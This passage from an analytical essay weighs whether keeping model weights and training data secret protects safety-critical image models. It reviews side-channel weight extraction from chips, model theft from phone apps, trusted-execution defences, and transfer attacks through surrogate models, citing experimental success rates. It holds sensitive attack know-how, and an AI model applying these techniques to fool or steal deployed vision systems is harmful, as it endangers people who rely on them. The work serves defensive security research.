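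Recovering a million weights at five minutes each would take about nine and a half years, but a thousand computers working in parallel could do it in three and a half days. Horvath and colleagues therefore consider models of moderate size well within reach of attackers with good resources. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and to have a second device of the same type for practice. For 8-bit weights, the attacker must also be able to choose the inputs. That is easy on a development board but harder in a finished product, where the chosen inputs would have to pass through a camera and whatever processing follows it.

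Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. This is reasonable advice for a hospital that keeps its scanner in a locked room, but a carmaker can't prevent physical access when the attacker is a customer who owns the car.

In March 2026, a team with some of the same members made the attack much more efficient in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). They targeted the Orin Nano's tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the calculations in large networks. They modelled the combined signal of 32 parallel calculations, where BarraCUDA had modelled a single one, and this cut the number of recordings needed from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

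*Kraken* also tests whether an antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card, on the other side of a pane of glass, can pick up signs of individual weights in a language model. The researchers assumed that they already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept that is not yet practical, and nobody has shown that an attacker could copy a driving model from a nearby car.

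The newer paper describes extracting every layer of a model as challenging even at close range, mainly because of the computation required. Its attack is better than the one in the BarraCUDA paper, but its assessment is more cautious, partly because the two teams had models of different sizes in mind. Extraction also takes less work when a developer starts from a public model and adjusts only a small part of it, as many do, because an attacker then needs to extract only that part.

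A similar attack called TPUXtract recovers a model's design settings but not its weights. *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, an announcement from North Carolina State University, describes how the university's researchers measured a Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks inside devices. They matched the signal from the first layer against 5,000 recorded examples, used the result to choose examples for the second layer, and continued through the last layer. This gave them each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91% accuracy. The announcement describes this as recreating the model with that accuracy, but someone with only the settings still has to train the network and will end up with different weights. TPUXtract does recover the settings that BarraCUDA assumes the attacker already knows, so a maker can't rely on keeping the architecture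 secret to protect the weights.

### Models taken from phone apps

Attacks on phone apps show what happens when a model has little or no hardware protection. Some of these apps could do real harm if they failed. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that checks a photograph of the user's skin for melanoma.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the largest test of this kind, in which researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. The most basic method is to unpack an app and look for files in standard model formats. If the developer has encrypted the file, the app must still decrypt it before using it, and an attacker can try to copy it from memory at that moment. More advanced methods like this did well in the laboratory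 but often failed on real apps. Huang and colleagues likewise call model theft "far from trivial" in practice, because developers sometimes use their own encryption or unusual software. An attacker can therefore collect many models from apps but can't be sure of getting a particular one.

An attacker who steals a model from a phone app may be able to make it more useful by restoring its ability to compute gradients. Phone apps usually contain a version of the model that can only produce answers. In a study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, a tool called REOM restored this ability in 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. White-box attacks on the restored models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

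This comparison shows how much an attacker can gain from having the weights, though the gain depends on how good the black-box attack is. Withholding the weights helped the network of Mądry and colleagues much less, so a maker who looked only at REOM's 10.23% would overestimate how much secrecy helps.

Developers can also disguise the model, for example by splitting up its operations and altering the weights in ways that cancel out when the app runs. Huang and colleagues report that one such method, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that attackers could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased the app's use of working memory by 28%. But the disguised model must still produce the original answers, so the information needed to undo the disguise must be somewhere on the phone, where an attacker who watches the app run can look for it.

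### The defenders' reply

Researchers who design defences mostly try to protect the weights with a trusted execution environment. Whole models run too slowly there, so the GPU does the heavy calculation on a disguised copy of the weights kept in ordinary memory, and the trusted environment only removes the disguise from the results.

*Amulet*, the scheme by Mao and colleagues, does this by multiplying the weights by secret random matrices. The idea is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The trusted environment chooses two secret matrices, P and Q, and places the product PWQ in ordinary memory. For each image it gives the GPU a disguised input, Q⁻¹x, and the GPU computes

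(PWQ)(Q⁻¹x) = PWx.

The trusted environment multiplies this by P⁻¹ and obtains Wx, the correct result. The owner can watch everything the GPU does without seeing W, x or Wx. Real networks also contain steps that are not matrix multiplications, and Mao and colleagues had to design separate disguises for those. In return, the trusted environment is needed only twice per image, at the beginning and the end. Many earlier schemes needed it at every layer, and one of them, Slalom, made a standard image network run 14 times slower.

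Mao and colleagues prove mathematically that an attacker can learn nothing about the original weights from the disguised ones. Speed remains a problem for systems that must react in real time. The delay is 2.8 to 4.8 times the usual, so the 10-millisecond model from the earlier example would take 28 to 48 milliseconds. A camera that records 30 images a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so the maker might need a faster chip or a smaller model to keep up.

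Better hardware support could reduce the slowdown. Huang and colleagues review TZ-LLM, a system for language models that brings the phone's neural-network accelerator into the protected area. TZ-LLM adds between 5% and 28% to the wait for the first piece of text and less than 5% to the time taken to generate the rest. But Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted standard way for developers to run models like this.

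Several earlier disguises have already failed, which is a reason for caution about the new ones. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes two ways to defeat them. One scheme, NNSplitter, replaced only 0.002% of the weights and kept the true values in the trusted environment. The weights of a normally trained network form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the replacements show up as clusters that break it. An attacker can then retrain only those weights. Other schemes disguised every weight with a simple transformation. When the maker had started from a public model, the private weights resembled the public ones closely enough for an attacker to match them and reverse the transformation.

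Zheng and colleagues propose splitting each filter into shared and individual parts, mixing in decoys and shuffling the order. Only the trusted environment holds the information needed to put the real parts back together. In their tests, the best available attacks did no better than random guessing. The tests were demanding and in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker had up to 10% of the training data and full knowledge of the method.

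They also assume that the trusted environment is perfectly secure, and Mao and colleagues assume that nobody can read its memory. Attacks that use voltage faults or electromagnetic measurements target these protections. On Tesla's computer, the researchers could take the key from another part of the chip, so they did not have to defeat the secure memory that holds the weights. The new schemes make it much harder to steal a model with software alone, and a maker has to protect only a few secret values instead of millions of weights. But those values still have to stay secret in a chip that the attacker owns, and hiding them does not stop the attacker from querying the model.

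### One opened device and the rest of the fleet

A manufacturer can give each car its own keys, so a key taken from one car will not unlock another. This does not help if all the cars contain the same model, because an attacker who unlocks one copy already has the model stored in the others.

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this danger and tested a remedy. They assumed that an attacker extracts the model from one device, computes adversarial examples on it, and uses them against other devices running the same application. They tested several common types of network on standard image datasets and counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

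Their remedy, VeilNN, gives each user an individually altered model. It adds redundant parts to the network, changes some of the weights slightly, and splits, merges and inserts layers, so that the models differ inside but perform almost the same task. The researchers compared it with other defences by the share of attacks that failed on the other devices. Where there is a range, the lower figure is for the strongest attack:

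| Defence | Attacks that failed on other devices |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, same model everywhere | 0% |
| Network with random elements | at most 5.19% |
| Separately retrained models | 29.83% to 44.29% |
| VeilNN | 35.29% to 56.92% |

Adversarial training failed completely because the attacker could search for examples that fooled the hardened model and then use them on identical copies. Adding random elements helped little, and fewer than 1% of attacks failed when the attacker could try ten times. Retraining the model for each device worked far better, but most attacks still succeeded because retrained models make many of the same mistakes.

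Across five types of attack, an average of 49.19% of attempts failed against VeilNN at its recommended settings. Zhang and colleagues call this a 49.19% reduction in the attack success rate, but by their own definition it is the share of attacks that failed. About half of the attacks still worked on devices that the attacker had never opened. VeilNN is a real improvement over a fleet of identical models, but far from enough for a system whose failure can kill someone. An attacker could also buy several units and look for examples that fool all of them.

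The remedy also made the altered models about 3% less accurate than the original, on average. Slightly different versions are much harder to accept in a landing aid than in a phone app, because a maker of aircraft equipment or medical devices would have to show that every variant is safe. At present it tests one model and installs it everywhere.

### Theft from the maker

Giving each device its own variant of the model also makes the maker's original more valuable to an attacker. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who had opened a single device succeeded against the others 45.51% of the time. An attacker with the original model, from which all the variants came, succeeded 80.03% of the time. A device need not contain the original, but the maker has to keep it to produce more variants.

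An intruder on the maker's servers, or an employee with access to them, can bypass all the protections in the device. In Tesla's design, the servers supply both the encrypted weights and the key that decrypts them. In *Amulet*, a server likewise encrypts the model, then sends the key to the device after verifying its trusted environment. Both designs assume that the server is secure. Engineers who train and test a model also need its weights in usable form, so encrypting the version in the product doesn't restrict their access.

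Carelessness alone can expose the weights, as with the models that Trend Micro found in open online storage. Against this kind of theft, a maker has to rely on the measures that any company uses for valuable files, such as limiting access and recording who copies what. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so without those records a maker might treat the weights as secret for years after somebody had taken a copy.

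## Attacking an unseen model by way of a similar one

Even if a maker keeps the weights secret, an attacker can compute an attack on a different model that does the same job and try it on the secret one. This undermines the second assumption in Valentin's argument, that nobody can compute an effective attack without the weights. In experiments, these attacks work well against ordinary models and much less well against adversarially trained ones. Secrecy therefore gives the least protection to a maker who relies on it instead of hardening the model.

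### How the attack works

A transfer attack has three steps:

1. The attacker gets a surrogate. For many tasks, somebody has already published a suitable model. Otherwise the attacker gathers images like the ones the target sees, labels them with the correct answers and trains a model on them.
2. The attacker computes an adversarial example on the surrogate. This is an ordinary white-box attack, because the surrogate's weights are on the attacker's own computer.
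3. The attacker gives the altered image to the target, hoping that it makes the same mistake.

(With a real vehicle, the attacker would also have to get the alteration in front of the camera, which is a separate difficulty.)

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much of the damage carries over. They measured a change to an image by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and allowed the attacker a length of ε. Write ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's error and g for the gradient of the target's. The attacker does the most damage to the surrogate by moving the image along ĝ. For small changes, the target's error then rises by about

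Δℓ = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's own weights has ĝ = g, so the cosine is 1 and the error rises by the full ε‖g‖. An attacker with a surrogate gets only the fraction cos θ of that.

The length ‖g‖ measures how sensitive the target is, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine measures how similar the harmful changes are for the two models. Demontis and colleagues found that a stable surrogate also helps, which the formula does not show. A complicated model's error has many small peaks, and their positions depend on the images it was trained on. An attack that climbs one of these peaks exploits a quirk that the target probably doesn't share. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, done without querying the target, simpler surrogates usually worked better.

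The attacker doesn't need to copy the maker's training method either. In tests on small photographs, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that attacks transferred best from surrogates trained to be smooth, even compared with surrogates given the same kind of training as the target.

The target doesn't need to have a gradient. A random forest combines the votes of decision trees that compare single pixel values with thresholds, so attackers can't run a gradient attack on it directly. But Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests with small changes to images, computed on other models. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

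### The linear example with a surrogate

In the earlier linear example, an attacker with the weights could move the score by 5.9 by changing each pixel value by one brightness level, and an attacker who got some directions wrong moved it less. An attacker with a surrogate is in the second position, using the signs of the surrogate's weights as guesses. When the weights differ in size, a pixel with a large weight counts for more. If the two models' signs agree on a share q of the target's total weight, the score moves by

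(2q − 1) × 5.9.

If the two models agree on 60% of the weight, the transfer attack shifts the score by 20% of the white-box amount, or about 1.2. If the model's answer changes when the score crosses zero, this attack defeats an input with a margin (the score's distance from zero) of 1 but not one with a margin of 2. An attacker with the weights easily defeats both.

Larger changes to the input make up for a poor surrogate. If the attacker can change each pixel value by five brightness levels instead of one, an attack built on the same surrogate moves the score by the full 5.9. A success rate measured with a limit of 16/255 per pixel value is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a limit of 4/255.

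Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give another reason to distrust the larger budget of 16/255 that is common in this research. Changes of that size can degrade an image enough to lower the accuracy of many models at once, even if the models share no weakness. They recommend 4/255 for attacks that only need to produce some wrong answer, and testing only on images that every model gets right beforehand, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

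### The blind attacker

Demontis and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Biggio and others with the first attacks through a surrogate. Researchers soon found that an adversarial example computed on one network often fooled another with a different architecture or training data. Papernot and colleagues then used surrogates to attack models hosted by companies such as Amazon. They could still query those models, and they used the answers to train a closer surrogate.

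In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested a "blind" attacker, who has a small set of labelled images but no access to the target, not even to query it. They trained a surrogate on 100 handwritten digits and checked it on another 50. When they changed up to 10% of the pixels in each image, 66% of the attacks carried over to a target network that classified 99.35% of unaltered digits correctly. At 20% of the pixels, 78% carried over. The method also worked to some extent on traffic signs and on classifiers the researchers built with Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

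As a defence, Hosseini and colleagues trained the target to answer "invalid" when an input looked tampered with. This cut blind attackers' success rate to zero on the digits and below 10% on the traffic signs. They suggest that a self-driving car could ask a human to take over when it gets an "invalid" answer. That protects against a wrong answer, but an attacker who only wants to put a landing aid out of action could still do so by making it answer "invalid".

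### Thirteen attacks on ordinary and hardened models

These early targets were small, and most had no serious defence. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested newer attacks on much stronger models. They used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and allowed changes of 4/255, or four brightness levels. An attack succeeded if the model's answer changed. Of their 13 attacks, nine relied on transfer alone and four also queried the target.

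The first comparison was between two copies of ResNet50, a common image network, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary copy. Against the adversarially trained copy, none reached 17%, and the nine pure transfer attacks all stayed below 3%.

One of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, trains the surrogate a little further in large steps and saves many versions of it. An attack that works on all these versions is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. In a second set of tests, LGV succeeded 87.39% of the time against the ordinary ResNet50 and 2.17% of the time against a model that other researchers had adversarially trained in 2020. That model was a smaller network, ResNet18, so training was not the only difference, but LGV's success rate fell just as steeply between the two copies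 of ResNet50, from 90% to less than 3%.

At 16/255, LGV succeeded almost every time against the ordinary copy and about 15% of the time against the hardened one. Running the attacks for five times as many steps raised the success rate by only a percentage point or two.

Djilani and colleagues also tested eight other hardened models. The newest were trained on much larger and more varied sets of altered images, and most transfer attacks against them succeeded less than 1% of the time. One exception combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. It was among the best under white-box attack, but transfer attacks succeeded against it two or three times as often as against comparable models, probably because its ordinary half resembled the attackers' surrogates. A maker who keeps such a combination secret could easily overestimate its robustness by looking only at its white-box score.

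### Choosing a hardened surrogate

All the surrogates in those tests had ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to hardened surrogates, attacks on hardened targets succeeded much more often. Against Swin-L, the most robust model they tested, the success rate of the most successful attack, BASES, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. BASES combines several surrogates and uses the target's outputs to weight them, so it isn't a pure transfer attack. But the success rate of a simple attack that never queries the target also rose, from 0.51% to 8.94%.

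The formula from Demontis and colleagues explains the improvement. Djilani and colleagues compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images and found that a hardened target's gradients align better with a hardened surrogate's than with an ordinary one's, even when the target and hardened surrogate have very different designs.

Hardened surrogates did worse than ordinary ones against the ordinary target, by 35 percentage points on average. An attacker therefore gains from knowing whether the maker has hardened the model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. On ImageNet, ordinary surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 25 points more than the best hardened surrogate did. Against hardened targets, even the least effective hardened surrogate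 did better than the ordinary ones, but only by 1.7 points.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a maker can benefit from concealing whether a model has any defence. Concealment helps most against an attacker who gets only one try, since someone with several tries can use an ordinary surrogate first and a hardened one next. They also calculate that testing with only ordinary surrogates, the usual practice, can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. A maker who tested a hardened model this way would get a very reassuring result and might wrongly credit secrecy for it.

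### What secrecy adds to a hardened model

To find out what secrecy contributes, the transfer results have to be compared with white-box attacks on the same models. Djilani and colleagues report both for their hardened models, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for the white-box figures. The table gives the best result among the nine pure transfer attacks:

| Target | Transfer, ordinary surrogate | Transfer, hardened surrogate | White-box |
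|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 87.39% | 81.34% | at most 100% |
| Hardened ResNet18 | 2.17% | 14.40% | 50.53% |
| Hardened ConvNeXt-L | 1.19% | 9.74% | 25.95% |
| Hardened Swin-L | 1.22% | 8.95% | 25.98% |

A white-box attack on the ordinary model can succeed at most 100% of the time, so hiding its weights prevents at most about one attack in eight. For the hardened models, hiding the weights prevents between three fifths and three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even if the attacker has a hardened surrogate. That difference is much too large to ignore, although some of it may come from AutoAttack being more thorough than the other attacks, and a better surrogate would narrow it.

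In the linear example, hiding the weights protects an input with a margin of 1 only once the maker has hardened the model. An attacker can move the ordinary model's score by 5.9 with the weights or 1.2 with the surrogate, and either is enough. Suppose adversarial training makes the model a quarter as sensitive. The attacker can then move the score by about 1.5 with the weights, which still works, but by only 0.3 with the surrogate, which is too little.

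Hardening also matters more than secrecy in these results. About 26% of attacks would succeed against the hardened Swin-L even if its maker published the weights, compared with 87% against an ordinary model with secret weights. This counts against Valentin's proposal to leave hardening out of certification and rely on withholding the model.

Valentin could reply that hardening makes a model less accurate on every flight, while attacks are rare. The hardened ImageNet models that Fenaux and colleagues collected classified 71.7% of unaltered photographs correctly on average, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary ones. A few points of accuracy could matter more to the safety of a landing aid than a rare attack. Djilani and colleagues think this loss of accuracy has largely disappeared for very large models trained on very varied data, but such a model may be too large for the computer in a car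 or an aircraft.

The success rates for secret hardened models are still high for a safety-critical system. If 9% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. All these experiments used models that sort images into categories, not models that estimate a quantity such as an aircraft's offset from the centreline.

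### When the change exceeds what training prepared for

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against changes of about the size it was trained on. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, show how much of the protection disappears beyond that. They took 36 network designs and trained a hardened version of each, using changes of up to 2/255. For the transfer tests they chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. They then attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with changes of 16/255, eight times as large as in training. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a better attack:

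| | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 64% | 78% |
| Attack from ordinary surrogates | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Attack from hardened surrogates | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Hardened models kept most of their accuracy against attacks built on ordinary surrogates but lost most of it against attacks built on other hardened models. Awad and colleagues think this is because hardened models learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. Their hardened network used an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A change that disrupts a feature many models use is more likely to fool all of them.

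Awad and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the hardened models, using smaller changes. At 5/255, the same eight targets averaged only about 10% accuracy. An attacker without the weights therefore needed changes about three times as large to do nearly as much damage. Secrecy forced the attacker to alter the image more visibly, which helps if a person might notice. It would help little against someone who can paint markings on a runway, because they have no reason to limit the change to a few brightness levels.

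Unlike Djilani and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that hardened surrogates were also slightly better against ordinary targets, probably because their surrogates were only mildly hardened. A mildly hardened model can be smoother than an ordinary one while still sharing many of its weaknesses. The larger budget may also have contributed. Djilani and colleagues used strongly hardened surrogates and say that their results complement those of *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, which studied mild hardening.

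Hiding the architecture gives an ordinary model some protection of its own. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that a basic attack computed on four surrogates at once succeeded almost every time on those four, but between 32% and 68% of the time on four ordinary models of other designs. Awad and colleagues found that an ordinary surrogate worked especially well against a larger model from its own family. But a maker can't count on the attacker guessing the wrong family, since TPUXtract can work out a network's design from a chip's electromagnetic signals.

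### Published models as surrogates

Anyone can download strongly hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking, so attackers don't have to train their own. Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues both used it. In the tests on Swin-L, such surrogates raised the success rate of the best pure transfer attack from about 1% to 9%. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers can use a published defence as a stand-in for private defences of the same kind, and that switching at random between several similar defences may not help.

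Wang and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the model. They computed attacks through one purifier and tried them on others, with changes of 4/255, and 80.4% succeeded on average. They used the same classifier behind every purifier, so the attacker knew everything except the purifier. Developers who put a secret purifier in front of a public model can therefore expect little protection from it.

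Makers also benefit from published models. They can start from a strong model instead of an ordinary one and use the others to test their product. *PubDef* (2023) considers an attacker who has every public model for a task but cannot refine an attack by querying the target. The maker can download those models too and train the product to resist attacks computed on them. *PubDef* considers this kind of attacker realistic for logins and malware detection, where a failed attempt gives the attacker away. Failed attacks on a camera system are harder to notice, because they may look like images that the model read correctly.

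Adapting a public model adds risk because an attacker can download the same model and use it as the surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested every pairing of 60 models that detect faked images and found that attacks transferred better between models built on the same underlying network. A low success rate from one surrogate, or even a low average over many, could hide weaknesses that another surrogate exposed. To learn how well secrecy protects a product, its maker therefore has to attack it from many surrogates, including hardened ones and any public model it was built from, and judge it by the attack that succeeds most often.

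## Does keeping the training data secret stop the attack?

Valentin also recommends hiding some or all of the training data, assuming that nobody can build a good surrogate without it. In experiments, surrogates trained on other images of the same kind do less damage than those trained on the target's own images, but they often still do a lot. How much secrecy helps depends mainly on how hard it is for outsiders to collect similar images and on whether the maker started from a public model.

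### What the training data gives an attacker

An attacker who has the training images can train a surrogate model with decision boundaries similar to the target's. According to *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), this helps because knowing that the target does well on certain data rules out most of the models it could be. Images that only resemble the training set also rule out some models.

A linear model shows what the exact images add. Write the target's weights as s + e₁, where s is what any large sample of runway images would teach and e₁ comes from the quirks of the maker's own sample. An attacker who trains on other images gets s + e₂. The two sets of quirks are unrelated, so with many weights they point in almost perpendicular directions, and the angle θ between the two models' gradients satisfies

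cos θ = |s|² / √((|s|² + |e₁|²)(|s|² + |e₂|²)).

In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, cos θ is the share of the white-box damage that a transfer attack achieves. If the quirks of the target (e₁) and the surrogate (e₂) are each as large as the part the models have in common (s), that share is 0.5. An attacker who collects a vast number of images can shrink e₂ to almost nothing, but this raises the share only to 0.71, because other people's images don't reproduce e₁. With the maker's own images, the attacker could reproduce e₁ too and reach 1, although a deep network would stay below 1 because its training involves chance. Keeping the data secret therefore hides e₁ but not s. A maker with very few images gets a large e₁, which makes the model harder to attack through a surrogate but also worse at its job.

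An attacker who has the training data can also see which classes the model was trained to recognize, how common each one was, and what is missing. If a landing aid's training images include no snow, an attacker can guess, without building a surrogate model, that the aid may do badly on a snowy runway. Hiding such a gap is a poor substitute for filling it, because snow could cause the same failure without an attacker.

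### Separate images for the same task

The most direct test is in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), where Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues trained models to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and cancer in slides of lymph nodes. They split each of the three public image collections into halves with no patient in common. They trained the target models on one half and the attacker's surrogate models on the same half, the other half, or only part of the other half. The attacker could change each pixel value by about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels and could not query the target.

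The scores below are AUCs. For a single disease, the AUC is the chance that the model rates a random diseased image as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Surrogate and target had the same architecture:

| Surrogate's training images | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The target's own | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
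| Others, about as many | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Others, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

An attacker who had as many images as the maker, but none in common, still caused about 70% of the damage possible with the target's own images on eye photographs and X-rays, and 43% on the slides. Halving the attacker's collection made a big difference only for the eye photographs, where the damage fell to about a quarter of that possible with the target's own images.

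When the surrogate also had a different architecture, training it on an equal number of different images clearly reduced the attack's damage for the eye photographs, but reduced it very little for the other two tasks. However, both sets of images came from the same collection. A real attacker might only have images from other hospitals and scanners, so keeping the training data secret probably protects the model somewhat more than these figures suggest.

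### Eight kinds of mismatch

An attacker who doesn't know the training data usually doesn't know the architecture or the class proportions either. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested all three kinds of ignorance together. The name stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance. Each can match or differ between surrogate and target, which gives eight cases:

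| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | same | same |
| 2 | same | same | different |
| 3 | same | different | same |
| 4 | same | different | different |
| 5 | different | same | same |
| 6 | different | same | different |
| 7 | different | different | same |
| 8 | different | different | different |

They chose three tasks with two classes each: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women. For every task they collected one set of 10,000 images through Bing and another through Google. They trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which made 72 models. Within each task, they used each of the 24 models as a surrogate to attack all 24, with seven computed attacks. Another 864 tests used simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, which brought the total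 to 12,960 tests.

The attacks weakened most when the surrogate and the target had different architectures. All the computed attacks did better in cases 1, 2, 5 and 6, where the architectures matched, and most of them almost failed in the other four. A surrogate with the right architecture and data from the wrong search engine therefore worked better than one with the right data and the wrong architecture. When the architectures differed, crude edits such as the black square often did better than a computed attack. The exception was an attack designed to transfer between models, which was the strongest in most cases and succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases on men and women.

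If the architecture is the attacker's biggest obstacle, as this ranking suggests, a maker who hides the training data must also keep the architecture secret, which is difficult in a device that the attacker owns.

The study gives less information about data sources than its size suggests. Alecci and colleagues used surrogate models trained on Bing images to attack targets trained on Google images, and vice versa, at a 20/80 balance. For cats and dogs, success rates were almost the same in both directions. For men and women, the Google models were easier to fool, but they were also less accurate on unaltered images. Alecci and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset affects transfer. However, the surrogate and target data came from different sources in both directions, so the comparison can't show how much an attacker loses by not having the target's data. They removed duplicates within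 each set but don't describe checking for images returned by both search engines.

The effect of class balance depended on the direction of the attack. In the task of telling men from women, if the target was trained on four women for every man, the strongest attack could reliably make it mistake a man for a woman, whatever the class balance of the surrogate's training data. It was extremely hard to make the target mistake a woman for a man.

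In a screening program, disease is usually the rarer class, so the easier attack would be to make a sick patient look healthy, which is also the more dangerous one. An attacker can guess that disease is rare without seeing the training data. The maker can do more about this by balancing the classes during training than by hiding their proportions. Bortsova and colleagues balanced the classes this way for the eye photographs.

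These tests also allowed large changes, up to 30% of a pixel's range, so the attacks' success rates don't apply to changes too small to notice.

### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar images

Researchers at Thales, a French defence and electronics company, applied the same scheme to models that detect faked images of faces. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five detectors with changes of up to 9/255. They used projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method, and an attack called FPBA that also alters the frequency patterns some detectors rely on. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors got wrong:

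| Setting | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same dataset | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Other model, same dataset | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same model, other dataset | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Other model, other dataset | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues trained every surrogate and every target on the same dataset, FaceForensics++, and took only the test images from another, Celeb-DF. The last two rows therefore measure attacks on unfamiliar images by an attacker who has the defender's training data. They don't support the paper's inference that attackers can do serious damage without that data. If the dataset were secret, the attacker would have to train the surrogate on something else.

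The figures for Celeb-DF also include images that the detectors would have got wrong without an attack. The detectors' average AUC on unattacked images was 0.954 for FaceForensics++ but 0.798 for Celeb-DF. These mistakes probably account for a good part of the 65.1%, and may explain why switching to another model did not lower the success rates on Celeb-DF.

To harden the detectors, Serrano and colleagues tried eleven forms of adversarial training. The most varied form used all three attacks computed on all five detectors. Averaged over the attacks, it cut the success rate from 85.7% to 5.2% with the same model and from 68.7% to 6.2% with another model. On Celeb-DF, however, the rate rose slightly, from 53% to 57.3% with the same model and from 55.8% to 57% with another. The lowest rate there with another model was 48.9%, from training on FPBA examples alone.

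Adversarial training therefore protected the detectors on images like those they had learned from, but hardly at all on others. This makes gaps in the training data more useful to an attacker, who can look for conditions that the adversarial training did not cover. A maker that tests an adversarially trained landing aid only on images from its own flights could miss the problem.

### Ways round a secret dataset

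An attacker can often use other images in place of the secret ones. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that denying access to the training data is meaningless if the attacker can gather about as many suitable samples. The medical results suggest this is slightly too strong, since the exact images still gave the attacker an advantage. But many makers don't have exclusive images to protect. Fenaux and colleagues regard transfer attacks as the most realistic kind partly because training data typically comes from public sources.

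Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, considered an attacker with at most 20 images from two classes, no queries, and no access to the model or its training data. An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them, so they instead trained a network to turn every image of a class into one chosen example of that class, which forces it to learn what distinguishes the two classes.

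Attacks computed on these tiny surrogates cut the average accuracy of eight ImageNet models to 31%. Attacks computed on a standard surrogate trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets cut it to 36%, and those computed on ordinary classifiers trained on 20 images cut it only to 81%. The comparison with the standard surrogate seems to have favoured the tiny ones, because their attacks got an extra refinement step.

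These attacks also needed large changes to the image, of about 25 brightness levels. On a commercial system that recognises celebrities, attacks using surrogates trained on ten faces cut accuracy to 15.4%, close to the 14.3% achieved with a model trained on millions. With changes of about 20 levels, the figures were 33.7% and 21.9%, so the extra data helped more when the changes were smaller.

Li and colleagues conclude that keeping the model and training data confidential and limiting queries, the main measures on Valentin's list, are no longer adequate. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't solve the problem either, since their attacks cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 39%. But all their tests allowed large changes, so the evidence is weaker for subtler ones.

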